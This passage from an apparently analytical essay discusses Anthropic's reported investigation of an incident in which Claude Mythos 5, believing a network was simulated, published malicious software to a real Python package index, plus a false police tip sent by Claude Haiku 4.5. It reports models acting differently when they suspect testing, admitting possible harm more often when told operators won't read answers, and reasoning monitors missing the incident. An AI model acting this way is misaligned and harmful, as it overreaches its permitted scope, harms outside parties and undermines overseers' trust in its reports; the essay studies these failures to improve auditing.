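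A test can also be partly simulated and partly real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to find a piece of data in a simulated network while access to the real internet was deliberately left on. In 9 of 43 runs, its actions affected real people and organisations. During runs like these, "this server" can refer to a simulated machine at one point and a real one later, even though the model's instructions haven't changed.

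### Reading what a model takes its situation to be

Models often detect that they are in a test. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's findings on Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false tip, in three staged scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In all three, it often wrote that it was being tested, and Anthropic suspected that it also recognized the test when it didn't mention it. Anthropic therefore didn't trust the results as a guide to real emergencies. In earlier work on agentic misalignment, Anthropic asked Claude to decide whether it was in a test or a real deployment before acting, and Claude misbehaved less when it wrote that it was in a test.

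The September investigation studied the opposite mistake, in which a model treats the real world as a test. Claude Mythos 5 began among simulated machines, correctly believed they were simulated, and kept this belief when it reached the real internet. There it published malicious software in a public library of Python packages, and 15 outside machines installed it. In July, Anthropic had said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

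The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result that the original had received, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. The original's reasoning during the incident clearly described them that way in only 1% of cases.

This comparison somewhat overstates the bias, because the copies hadn't seen the prompt's statement that there was no internet access. Suppose that only one such test in 1,000 is connected by mistake, and that Claude sees something 100 times likelier on the real internet than in a simulation. The odds that the internet is real are then 100 to 999, or about 9%. Claude could recognise that the evidence favoured the real internet and still reasonably believe it was in a simulation. But a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to 91%,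 and a third to 99.9%. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions, so the prompt can't justify much of the bias.

The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had decided to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published, it almost never did. Its answers depended on more than the evidence, since it was about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) when told that the operators wouldn't read its answer.

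Activations gave weaker results. Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into English descriptions, produced signs that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 was calling it simulated. A second tool compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word. It found signs of words like "perhaps" and "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text. Anthropic regards both results as inconclusive. The word "real" in a description needs as much interpreting as the activation does. One description reported that a "real" payment page had loaded, which might mean that the page was outside the simulation, or only that it was working and not an error message.

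Changing what a model takes its situation to be provides a stronger test. The investigators did this by editing the text in front of the model and letting it continue:

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Signs that the internet was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from 11%, but acted outside the test about as often (roughly 45%) |
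| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the target was on the public internet | Never continued by the same route, though 22% of runs looked for a simulated alternative |
| Internal research model, on seeing a real company's name | None | Backed off in 5.5% of runs |
| Internal research model | Its own reasoning made to begin by saying the situation was real | Backed off in every run |
| Internal research model | Its own reasoning made to begin by saying the situation was simulated | Never backed off |

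In both models, a flat statement worked where evidence mostly didn't.

None of these methods can reveal what situation the model is actually in. Activations depend only on the weights and the input, so if a test exactly reproduces the input of a real deployment, every probe will give the same reading in both. Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, came close to this with test transcripts that none of their models could reliably tell from real deployment data. Testers want this, but it means that nobody could reliably use those models' activations to tell whether they were in a test or a real deployment.

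Anthropic's later replication of the Mythos 5 incident shows the same limit. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, and always said first that the environment was simulated. A probe that found this belief in all three models would be detecting a belief that was true in the replication but false in the original incident.

### Intention and harm

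An internalist could reply that when we judge a model's intentions, all that matters is what the model believes about its situation. An actor who fires what he believes is a prop gun doesn't intend to kill anyone, even if somebody has loaded it. Likewise, a model that attacks a simulated hospital while believing the hospital is real has shown a dangerous willingness to harm people, though no patient is at risk.

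This is right about intention, but it doesn't excuse Mythos 5. If it had been willing to act because it believed in the simulation, evidence against that belief should have made it more cautious. Instead, it became far more likely to say that the target might be real, and carried on as before. The flat statement did stop it, so whether the target was real did affect its behaviour. Its policy seems to have been to continue unless it was certain that the target was real, which is reckless. We can judge this from its inputs, its reasoning and its behaviour under changed inputs, without asking whether anyone was harmed.

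Externalists answer, correctly, that harm depends on the situation, but this doesn't support their theory of content. The second copy of the agent described at the start of this section would erase the hospital's records whether or not its states were *about* the hospital. The surroundings do determine whether the agent's belief was true, and a developer needs to know that to tell a model that reasoned badly from one that reasoned well and happened to be in a simulation.

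Harm is also a poor measure of how badly a model behaved. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines that installed the malicious package belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to check them. Philadelphia's police marked the false tip as spam. If the package had reached ordinary users, the model's intentions would have been no worse, but the damage could have been much greater. A safety team needs to assess intention and harm separately, because it would correct bad intentions by changing the model but could prevent much of the harm by disconnecting it.

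### What an auditor has to record

Besides activations, an auditor needs a record of:

1. **The connection.** Network logs should show what the model could reach. The prompt isn't enough, since all four prompts in the September incidents wrongly said that there was no internet.
2. **The referents.** For each name or address in the task, the auditor should note which system the test's designers meant, which system the model acted on, and who owned it.
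3. **The date and the full input.** This includes any notes the agent kept from earlier sessions and any limits on what it was allowed to touch. None of the September prompts said which systems were in scope.
4. **The effects.** Somebody has to check what arrived at the other end. Anthropic found the false police tip on 28 September, ten weeks after Claude had sent it.

The first two can't come from the model's own account, and having a second model read that account may not help. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

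Activations are the easiest part of the record to replace, because anyone with the weights and the full input can run the model again and recover them, apart from small rounding differences. But rerunning the model doesn't restore the internet as it was on the night of 18 July, so if the auditor doesn't record what the model was connected to at the time, that information may be lost.
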